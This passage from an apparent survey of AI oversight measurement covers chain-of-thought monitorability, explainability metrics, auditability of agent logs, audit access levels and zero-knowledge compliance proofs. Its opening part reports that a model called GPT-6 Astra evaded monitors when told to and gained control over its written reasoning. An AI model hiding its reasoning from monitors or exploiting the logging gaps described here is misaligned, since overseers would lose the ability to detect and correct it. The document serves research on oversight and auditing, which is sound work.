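Other researchers have begun to use OpenAI's tests. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, for instance, uses the released tests to compare two models. Comparing such scores with OpenAI's own would be risky, because OpenAI's reports cover the full set of tests, while the release omits those that rely on private or restricted data.

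OpenAI's latest results are less encouraging than those of 2025. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the hypothesis of Bürger and colleagues. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's openness about these results but argues that the company plays down the loss of monitorability.

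Models have also gained more control over their written reasoning, with scores rising from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast, a trade news site. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares this control with monitorability across 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on what the model has to control, such as its style or whether it mentions a topic, and on which monitorability test the researchers use. A rise in control therefore doesn't imply an equal loss of monitorability.

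OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that follow everything Astra does inside the company, including its reasoning, and alert people who can stop its work. A score for a monitor that reads only the reasoning may therefore understate how much the full system would catch.

Lower monitorability also makes other safety figures harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught it 80 times. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor again caught 80%, or that it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, and Astra evaded monitors mostly when OpenAI told it to, so the first explanation may well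 be right. But to the extent that the flags came from reading Astra's reasoning, their number alone is not enough to tell whether Astra misbehaved less.

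## Metrics for explainability

Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. For example, a manager may want to know why an invoice agent held a supplier's payment. That is a broader need than detecting one kind of behaviour, which a monitor does by reading the agent's reasoning.

Explainability probably has the longest record of attempted metrics among the properties that researchers measure by testing rather than by proof. One reason is that 1976 amendments to US credit law led to a requirement that lenders give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Another is that researchers developed many methods for explaining neural networks but had no correct explanations to compare the results with, so they invented scores instead. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, identified 41 metrics, few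 of which had a clear threshold for a good explanation.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided tests of interpretability by how closely they resemble real use. In a test with a real task, doctors might use explanations while diagnosing patients, and researchers would check whether the doctors made fewer errors. In a test with a simplified task, lay people might read an explanation and predict the model's output. A test with no people uses a formal score as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, and listed as an open problem which scores suit which applications.

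### A deletion test

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Many tests of it remove the features that an explanation names and see how much the model's score $s$ falls. If the explanation names a set of features $R$, two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

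Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without those features, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score.

Suppose the invoice agent holds any invoice with a high risk score, calculated as $s = 2a + 3c + d$. Here $a$ is the amount in thousands of euros, $c$ is the number of times the supplier has changed its bank details this year, and $d$ is how many days before the due date the supplier wants to be paid. An invoice with $a = 5$, $c = 2$ and $d = 4$ scores 20. Explanation A ranks the amount first, the bank changes second and the days third. Explanation B swaps the first two. The tester removes features in the order each explanation gives and averages the drop in the score after one removal and after two.

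The formula needs a number for every feature, so the tester has to replace a removed value with another. The table compares two sets of replacements, all zeros and the values on a typical paid invoice, which are 4, 0 and 3.

| Replacement value | Explanation | Drop after one removal | Drop after two | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A (amount first) | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Zero | B (bank changes first) | 6 | 16 | 11 |
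| Typical paid invoice | A (amount first) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Typical paid invoice | B (bank changes first) | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Explanation A wins when features are replaced with zeros, and B wins when they are replaced with typical values, even though the tester knows the model's equation exactly. Using zeros tests what separates this invoice from a blank one, while using typical values tests what separates it from one the agent would pay. A manager who asks why the agent held the invoice probably wants to know the second. An insertion test starts from the replacement values and restores features in order, and the better explanation is the one that makes the score rise faster. Here the winners are the same.

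Metrics can conflict even when removal is unambiguous. Suppose another model gives a risk of 0.7 if the supplier is new or its bank details have changed, and adds 0.2 if the invoice is marked urgent. An invoice with all three features scores 0.9. Removing "new supplier" changes nothing, because the changed bank details still give 0.7, while removing "urgent" lowers the score by 0.2, so "urgent" ranks higher on comprehensiveness. But "new supplier" alone gives 0.7 and "urgent" alone gives only 0.2, so "new supplier" ranks higher on sufficiency.

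Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two metrics can reverse each other's rankings. They also prove that each can conflict with a third metric, infidelity, which checks whether the numbers in an explanation predict how much the score changes. They argue that all three measure faithfulness, but that its definition is incomplete and each metric fills it in differently. A list of features does not specify whether the output depends on them or whether they would be enough to produce it, so a tester has to choose one reading before calling the list accurate.

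The setting sometimes justifies the choice of replacement value. For credit denials, one example in the official US guidance compares the applicant with others who scored at or slightly above the passing score, which supports a replacement value near that threshold. This comparison does not determine how to divide joint effects among features. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to an applicant's risk only when they occur together, while delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed would split the 4 equally, so a notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice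 would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### Stability, complexity and simulatability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of importance values for input $x$, a common measure is the largest change within a small distance $r$:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

An explanation method that attributes every decision to the invoice amount is perfectly stable, regardless of how the model behaves. And if the model treats invoices above €10,000 differently, a good explanation should change at that threshold.

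Complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads importance over the features. One measure is the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the total importance, ignoring signs. In the risk model, the three features have importances of 10, 6 and 4 relative to a blank invoice, which gives a complexity of 1.03. Relative to a typical invoice, they are 2, 6 and 1, which gives 0.85. A person may find the second explanation easier to understand. But complexity is calculated without reference to the model, so an explanation that names one irrelevant feature gets the best possible score of 0.

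Simulatability is how much better people predict a system's outputs after seeing explanations:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}$$

If the manager correctly predicts the agent's decision on 60 of 100 new invoices without explanations and on 75 with them, the gain is 15 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this kind of two-phase design, with both people and language models as predictors. Of the four families, only simulatability directly tests whether an explanation helps its reader.

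### Explanations that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether some popular kinds of saliency map depend on the model at all. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which had no real connection to the images, until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

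Plain gradient maps, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM. But guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps after the model's weights were randomised, and those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several rounds of randomisation, although the signed importance values no longer correlated with the original ones. People who judged these maps by eye could therefore easily mistake the outline of the object for an explanation.

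The checks can only rule methods out. A method that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass them, because new weights would give different noise.

Faithfulness metrics can give high scores to wrong explanations. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how Poppi and colleagues built Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong explanation that outscored leading methods on existing metrics. The review attributes this partly to the practice of removing parts of images, since the altered images may look unlike anything in the model's training data.

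### How often explanation methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often found that two methods explained the same prediction differently. It defines six measures of agreement based on the interviews. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features in the same position on both lists. For $k = 2$, explanations A and B of the held invoice have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0.

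Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, the rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. Some of the higher figures reflect the small number of features in the dataset. The criminal-justice data has only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6.

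In a separate study, practitioners described how they resolve such conflicts at work. Of the 14 who had met the problem, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, five had no way to resolve it, and only two suggested using a metric. The paper's headline figure of 86% for arbitrary or missing strategies refers to the first two groups, which total 12 people.

Two explanation methods that disagree may both be right if they measure different things, as with the two sets of importance values for the held invoice. The danger is that the user does not know what each method measures.

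### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of feature attribution methods cannot reliably answer some of the questions people use them to answer. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its importance values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's importance value depends only on that feature's effect.

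Suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates at which the user correctly identifies each kind, over all the models under consideration. For any rule that relies only on the importance values,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does equally well.

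Suppose a model scores an invoice's risk from its amount alone, giving 8 to an invoice for €4,000 and 10 to one for €5,000. With the smaller invoice as the baseline, completeness requires the amount's importance to be 2. The risk might still be rising at €5,000, or it might have peaked at €4,500 and be falling. The importance is 2 either way, so the supplier can't tell from it whether a slightly larger invoice would look more or less risky.

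The theorem applies to models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther away, including neural networks of reasonable size. It does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour can be recovered exactly from the importance values. It is also a worst-case result, so importance values might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether importance values can be used to determine the direction of a feature's effect, and whether the feature has much local effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as gradients, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets.

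One proposed approach is to define the user's question exactly and then query the model. For example, if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test detects such effects over 90% of the time and gives no false alarms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims another conflict, between faithfulness and stability, when features are strongly correlated. For example, of two equally accurate models, one may rely on an invoice's amount before tax and the other on its amount after tax. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them, so it cannot also be stable unless it leaves the two features unranked.

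### Whether the metrics agree

Recent comparisons of explainability metrics find moderate agreement at best. *DocXEval* (2026) used different metrics to rank explanation methods for models that process documents, then compared the rankings. One faithfulness metric correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, but two did not correlate with any of the rest. Three complexity metrics correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.66.

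*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from each explanation and scores how well it matches the model on new data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, this score's ranking of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with one established faithfulness metric and 0.43 with infidelity. The established metrics have settings, such as the size and number of random changes to the input, so two researchers who report "infidelity" may not have measured the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

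Metrics agree even less with people's judgments. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined explanations that describe what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Automated metrics correlated only weakly with people's ratings, and combining several metrics did not reliably help. Ratings are also an imperfect standard, because people may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

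### Language models as explainers and as judges

Researchers have adapted the same ideas to explanations that language models write. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) considers seven faithfulness metrics. Four of them alter a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. Cutting it short is a deletion test. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the missing text.

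To save money, researchers often replace the people in simulatability tests with language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one model read another's explanation and predict how the other would answer a related question, such as one about a patient with slightly different symptoms. The explanations helped with this prediction for every model tested.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the classifier's outputs in each test set were wrong, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70%, apparently because they solved the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little for three of the four predictors and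 did not help the fourth. In one comparison, an explanation that linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and one that linked it to words such as "professor" both scored 71.2%.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. An explanation that revealed only which class each label stood for, and nothing about how the classifier worked, beat every real method that Poché and colleagues tested. They recommend including such an explanation in every test of this kind and drawing more of the examples from the classifier's mistakes.

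### Checking metrics against known mechanisms

Defenders of explainability metrics can reply that these metrics are testable. Researchers can build a model or a task whose mechanism they know, write true and false explanations of it, and count how often a metric rates the true ones higher.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the sanity checks it had failed in 2018. The paper concludes that the outcome of the original checks depends on the data, so a method's failure on one dataset may not justify rejecting it everywhere. Krishna and colleagues describe other studies that compared explanations with the true importance of features in synthetic data. Shanklin and colleagues cite a study that evaluated metrics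 by how often they gave faithful explanations better scores than random ones.

These checks are valuable because they can expose a metric that rewards false explanations, as Fake-CAM did. They are much harder to extend to the systems people want explained, because the true importance of each feature in those systems is usually unknown, and a metric that works on images with a few objects may not work on a large language model. Knowing the mechanism also doesn't settle every dispute. The three-feature risk model is a single line of arithmetic, but the winner of the deletion test still depended on what the invoice was compared with.

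### Grading what a system provides

Standards bodies have tried to avoid these disputes by grading the transparency a system offers to the people around it. The engineering association IEEE (2021) published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. Its guiding principle is that people should always be able to find out why and how a system behaved as it did. The standard covers the engineering process and how a system's parts interact, but not the transparency of one system to another.

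According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard defines five levels for each stakeholder group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The draft distinguished users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Engineers can use the levels to assess an existing system or to specify what a new one must provide. For the invoice agent, a low level might require a written guide to the agent's rules for the manager, while a higher level might require a way for the manager to ask why the agent held a particular payment. An investigator would need different information, such as a record of what the agent had read.

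An assessor doesn't have to choose among 41 metrics before checking whether the manager has a way to ask "why". The separate levels also show when a system is transparent to its operator but not to the people it affects. But a system can give a false explanation on request, so a high level has limited construct validity as a measure of explainability unless somebody also tests the answers. Testing them would again require deciding what each answer claims. Because the levels are ordinal, an assessor should report them separately for each stakeholder instead of averaging them.

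## Auditability as a property of records and access

In the view closest to auditing, a system's governability depends on the evidence it leaves and who can access it. Suppose an investigator wants to know why the invoice agent paid a supplier twice last March. Testing today's agent would provide only weak evidence, because the company may have changed the agent's language model, tools and notes since then. The investigator needs records from March and permission to read them.

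*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) develops this view most precisely by distinguishing three terms. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system followed its rules and who is responsible if it did not. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, keep and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened and reaching a verdict. A system can therefore be auditable even if nobody audits it, but even an excellent auditor will fail if the evidence does not exist.

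In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability more broadly to include how an organisation develops, tests and documents a system. They separate auditability from explainability, because an auditor can check a system against a standard even if nobody can explain its internal workings. They also note that AI auditing lacks the standard metrics of older fields such as financial auditing.

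### Five questions about a record

Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of auditability, one for each part of a complete verdict: action recoverability (what the system did), lifecycle coverage (in what context), policy checkability (whether the action broke a rule), responsibility attribution (who was responsible) and evidence integrity (what protects the record from tampering).

Let $S$ be the actions that matter to an audit, such as payments and database queries. For an action $s$, let $F(s)$ be the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct its effect, and $\hat F(s)$ the fields the auditor can recover from the record. Action recoverability has two measures:

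$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{s \in S : \hat F(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s \in S_c}\frac{|F(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F(s)|}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of actions with any entry in the record. If a log lists every call to the bank without the amounts and accounts, its coverage is 1 but its fidelity is low.

Lifecycle coverage concerns phases, which are unbroken stretches of one kind of activity, such as a retry or an approval. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then changes the text, gets human approval and sends it. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was getting around the policy. Phase coverage is the share of phases that an auditor can identify from the record, and gap burden is the total length of the phases that the auditor cannot identify. Both are useful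 because phases vary in length, so a record that lacks one phase in ten may be missing one step or a thousand.

Policy checkability applies to rules that a machine can check, such as "every payment needs prior approval". Given a record $L$, a rule $\pi$ has one of three results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not settle the matter, written $\bot$. For responsibility, let $\rho(s)$ be the chain from the component that carried out an action back to whoever started it, and $\hat\rho(s)$ the part of the chain that an auditor can recover, starting from the component. For a set of rules $\Pi$,

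$$\text{decidability} = \frac{|\{\pi \in \Pi : \pi(L) \neq \bot\}|}{|\Pi|}, \qquad \text{attribution} = \frac{|\{s \in S : |\hat\rho(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}|}{|S|}$$

Suppose the invoice agent takes 100 relevant actions in 20 phases, and the log contains 95 of them. The other five are exchange-rate lookups from a single phase, when the agent's usual source was down. Of the logged actions, 40 are payments. An auditor needs five fields for each payment: the tool, its arguments, the result, the time and the approver. The log has no field for the approver. None of the company's ten rules concerns exchange rates, but four depend on who approved a payment. One forbids employees to approve invoices they submitted.

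| Question | Measure | Result for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Coverage | 95 of 100 actions, or 0.95 |
| What happened? | Fidelity | 0.92, because 40 of the 95 entries lack one field in five |
| In what context? | Phase coverage | 19 of 20 phases, or 0.95 |
| In what context? | Gap burden | 5 steps |
| Did it follow the rules? | Decidability | 6 of 10 rules, or 0.6 |
| Who was responsible? | Attribution | 55 of 100 actions, or 0.55 |

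An auditor could not use the log to determine compliance with four of the company's ten rules, even though the coverage of 0.95 alone would make the log look nearly complete.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule. The proof takes a few lines, because they count a rule as decidable only if the record supplies every field it requires. They admit that the result is not deep, but it is useful in practice. If the company starts logging the five missing lookups, coverage rises to 1 but decidability stays at 0.6. If it adds a field for the approver instead, coverage stays at 0.95, but decidability and fidelity rise to 1 and attribution rises to 0.95.

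Approved and unapproved payments leave identical entries in this log, so the auditor cannot tell them apart. The supervisor that could not see amendments had the same problem.

A rule may require a field only in some cases. If a director must approve payments above €10,000, a payment of €500 complies no matter who approved it, so the auditor does not need the approver's name. A rule that is undecidable from one record may also be decidable from another, since the manager's email may contain the approvals that the log lacks. The score also depends on how the company counts its rules. By splitting one of the six decidable rules into five narrower ones, the company could raise its score from 0.6 to 0.71 without changing the log.

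Missing fields seem to be common in practice. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that all showed some concern for principles such as fairness or privacy. The developers commonly logged model performance, but not the measures of fairness, privacy or explainability that an auditor would need to check those principles.

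### Did it happen or did nobody record it?

If the log contains a payment and no approval, the manager may never have approved it, or the software may have failed to record her approval. Paying without approval breaks a rule, but the auditor cannot tell whether that happened if the log may be incomplete. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest that systems might mark the beginning and end of each phase. An approval phase that began and ended without an approval would then be evidence of a violation, while a payment with no markers would suggest a gap in the log.

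Several of the measures depend on knowing which actions really took place. Coverage, for example, is a share of those actions. Testers know the total if they staged the run themselves, but an auditor who has only the log sees 95 actions and cannot tell that there were 100. For payments, the auditor can compare the log with the bank's statement, but an exchange-rate lookup may leave no trace anywhere else. A better solution is to write the log at a point that every tool call must pass through, such as the harness that Gu and Zhu designed. As long as nothing bypasses the harness, a missing entry then means that no call took place.

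Missing actions also make it harder to show compliance than a violation. A single logged payment to a forbidden account proves that the agent broke a rule against such payments, but an auditor can confirm compliance only if the log includes every payment. If the five missing actions had been payments, the auditor could not have confirmed compliance with any rule that covers all payments, and decidability might have been far below 0.6. The proposition about missing fields does not cover this case, because here whole entries are missing.

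### Protecting the record

Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity on an ordinal scale:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects the content of each entry.
- Level 2: each entry contains a digest of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks every later link.
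- Level 3: the system also signs entries digitally, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

The levels describe the technique, but its protection depends on who controls it. At level 2, someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the later digests without being detected, unless an outsider has kept a copy of one of those digests. At level 3, whoever holds the signing key can sign an altered log. An auditor should therefore ask which level the company claims and where it keeps the key.

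Records also cannot be protected retroactively. If the company signs its March log in June, the signature shows that nobody changed the log after June, but somebody may have changed it in April. Likewise, later analysis cannot recover information that the system never recorded and that left no other trace.

### Are five dimensions enough?

Nian and colleagues turn the measures into a yes-or-no answer by setting a threshold for each. A run is auditable, relative to a set of rules and a record, if coverage, fidelity, phase coverage, decidability, attribution and the integrity level all reach their thresholds and gap burden stays below its threshold. A high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on another, as it could in an average. With thresholds of 0.9, the invoice agent fails on decidability and attribution. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and with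 thresholds of 0.5 the same log could pass.

Nian and colleagues claim that the list needs exactly five dimensions. Each can fail while the others hold, so none is redundant. They argue that any candidate for a sixth is either part of one of the five or a constraint on how to design the record. They place timeliness under policy checkability, which includes a measure of the delay between a violation and when an auditor could establish it, and they treat privacy as a design constraint. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof. Their argument derives the dimensions from the five parts of a verdict, so it depends on whether that list of parts is right.

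Some cases suggest that the list is too short. If a fraudster took over the invoice agent, the agent could write "approved by the manager" beside a payment she never saw. The entry would have every field and the log would be signed, so all the scores could be perfect. Fidelity measures whether a field is present, and integrity concerns changes after writing, so neither catches an entry that was false from the start. The list also does not fully cover timeliness. Its measure of delay has no threshold, so a run could count as auditable even if an auditor could establish a violation only ten years later.

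The measures also leave out whether an auditor can get the evidence, although the paper's definition of auditability requires a system to expose it. Nian and colleagues could reply that $L$ means the record as a given auditor receives it. The same agent would then have one score for the company's own auditor and a much lower one for a supplier with a complaint. The five dimensions therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for a full verdict. A company should also report how it checks that entries are true and who may read them.

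### What the evidence supports

The paper's own evidence comes from three tools for different stages. The first, a scanner that examines code before deployment, reported 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the count is a proxy and weak evidence of how auditable any of the projects is. It may also be inflated, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it automatically classified 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

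The results for recording actions during a run are more convincing. A firewall called Aegis checks each tool call before it takes effect and writes a signed entry. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, whereas a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak reason for keeping poor records. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records which component made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

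A third tool is designed to identify which agent wrote what when the logs are gone. While several agents write a text together, it slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the key can later look for the pattern. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was between 21.5% and 24.5%. This is far too low for assigning blame, though other methods reached at most 4.2%. The two tests used different measures, so comparing them does not show how much removing the identifiers reduced accuracy.

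Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves. They have not yet audited a deployed system on all five dimensions and reached a verdict.

### What different kinds of access can establish

An auditor may ask to see more than records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compared several kinds of access. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than query them.

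An auditor with black-box access, which allows only queries, could send the invoice agent hundreds of invoices with hidden instructions and see whether it pays any of them. A single payment proves that the weakness exists, but if the agent pays none, the auditor needs statistics to judge how much that shows. The company could also prepare the agent for the expected tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

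White-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal activations, allows stronger tests. An auditor can use the model's gradients to search for harmful inputs far more efficiently, and can train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. Casper and colleagues describe a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Sample conversations can reveal this but cannot rule it out. If no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's internal activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

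Casper and colleagues call access to documents, source code, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. If the company's own tests had found that the agent misreads invoices in Polish, an auditor with those results would know where to look. Documents can also show whether a fault came from the training data or from a decision someone made knowingly.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on queries and argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries produce evidence about the system actually in use, while a company's documents might describe a different one. Queries also work for any kind of model and carry less risk than stronger access. The two papers are compatible, since Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful and object only to relying on them alone.

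The investigator of last March's double payment, though, needs the documents and logs most. Querying the model and inspecting its weights can show what it is able or likely to do, but not who approved the payment.

Companies often resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, such as giving auditors an interface for running white-box tests without copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the company's offices. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

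### Levels of assurance

Audits differ so much in depth that "independently audited" means little without further detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

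| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; some internal access, safety documents, logs and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud and faults outside the sample |
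| 3 | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, an auditor of the invoice agent would mostly take the company's description of its approval process on trust. At level 2, the auditor would choose her own sample of payments, check the approvals and ask the manager how she decides in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered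 levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Some proponents of AI auditing want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A company may have one well-controlled public product and an internal tool with much broader permissions. A system may also change soon after its audit, for example when somebody gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, so these proponents want findings to lapse automatically once an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

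Their framework also suggests how to handle undecidable rules. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A company that gains from an undecidable verdict has a reason not to record approvals. Counting unexplained gaps against the company would remove that reason, although it would sometimes penalise honest mistakes. The sociologist Michael Power raises the deeper worry that organisations may reshape their work to make it easy to audit.

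### Proving that a check was run without showing the system

Cryptography can ease the conflict between an auditor who needs evidence and a company that wants to keep its model secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to audits, using the example of a bank that must show that its credit scores come from an approved model.

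The invoice agent's risk scores could work in the same way. The company first commits to the approved model by giving the auditor a digest of it, so that it cannot later substitute a different model in the proof. Software then rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. Steps that do not fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, go into a lookup table. The company then proves that it knows secret numbers $w$ for which

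$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $x$ is the public input and $y$ is the public result. The secret numbers include the model's weights. To create the proof, the software encodes all the intermediate results in a polynomial, and the auditor's software checks the polynomial at a few points. The auditor learns that the committed model really gave this invoice a score of 20, but not what the weights are.

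Creating a proof is slow compared with running the model. For a model with 110 parameters, Scaramuzza and colleagues took about 0.6 seconds to create a proof and 0.16 seconds to check it, while running the model without a proof took about five millionths of a second. For an image model with 3.5 million parameters, creating a proof took about eight seconds. The language model inside an agent may have billions of parameters, and the researchers did not test one that large.

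The company could save time by proving only a random sample of its scores. Proving one in ten reduced the average proving time for the small model to about 59 milliseconds, but the unsampled scores have much weaker protection. If the company had falsified 20 scores, a random sample of one in ten would miss all of them about 12% of the time. The company could also use secure hardware that certifies what it has run. In other researchers' tests, this made models at most about twice as slow, but the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

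The company could also give a valid proof about the model it committed to and use a different one for its real invoices. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this a "deployment integrity gap" and compare such deception to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently during tests. To close the gap, the company would need secure hardware or a protected log that ties every real input and output to the committed model.

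In principle, the company could also prove that a program had checked its whole payment log and found no violation, without revealing its suppliers' names. This could ease the conflict between detailed records and privacy law, which Nian and colleagues leave unresolved. But a proof cannot make up for evidence missing from the log. If the log has no field for the approver, for example, the program cannot check the approvals.

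### Logs under the EU AI Act

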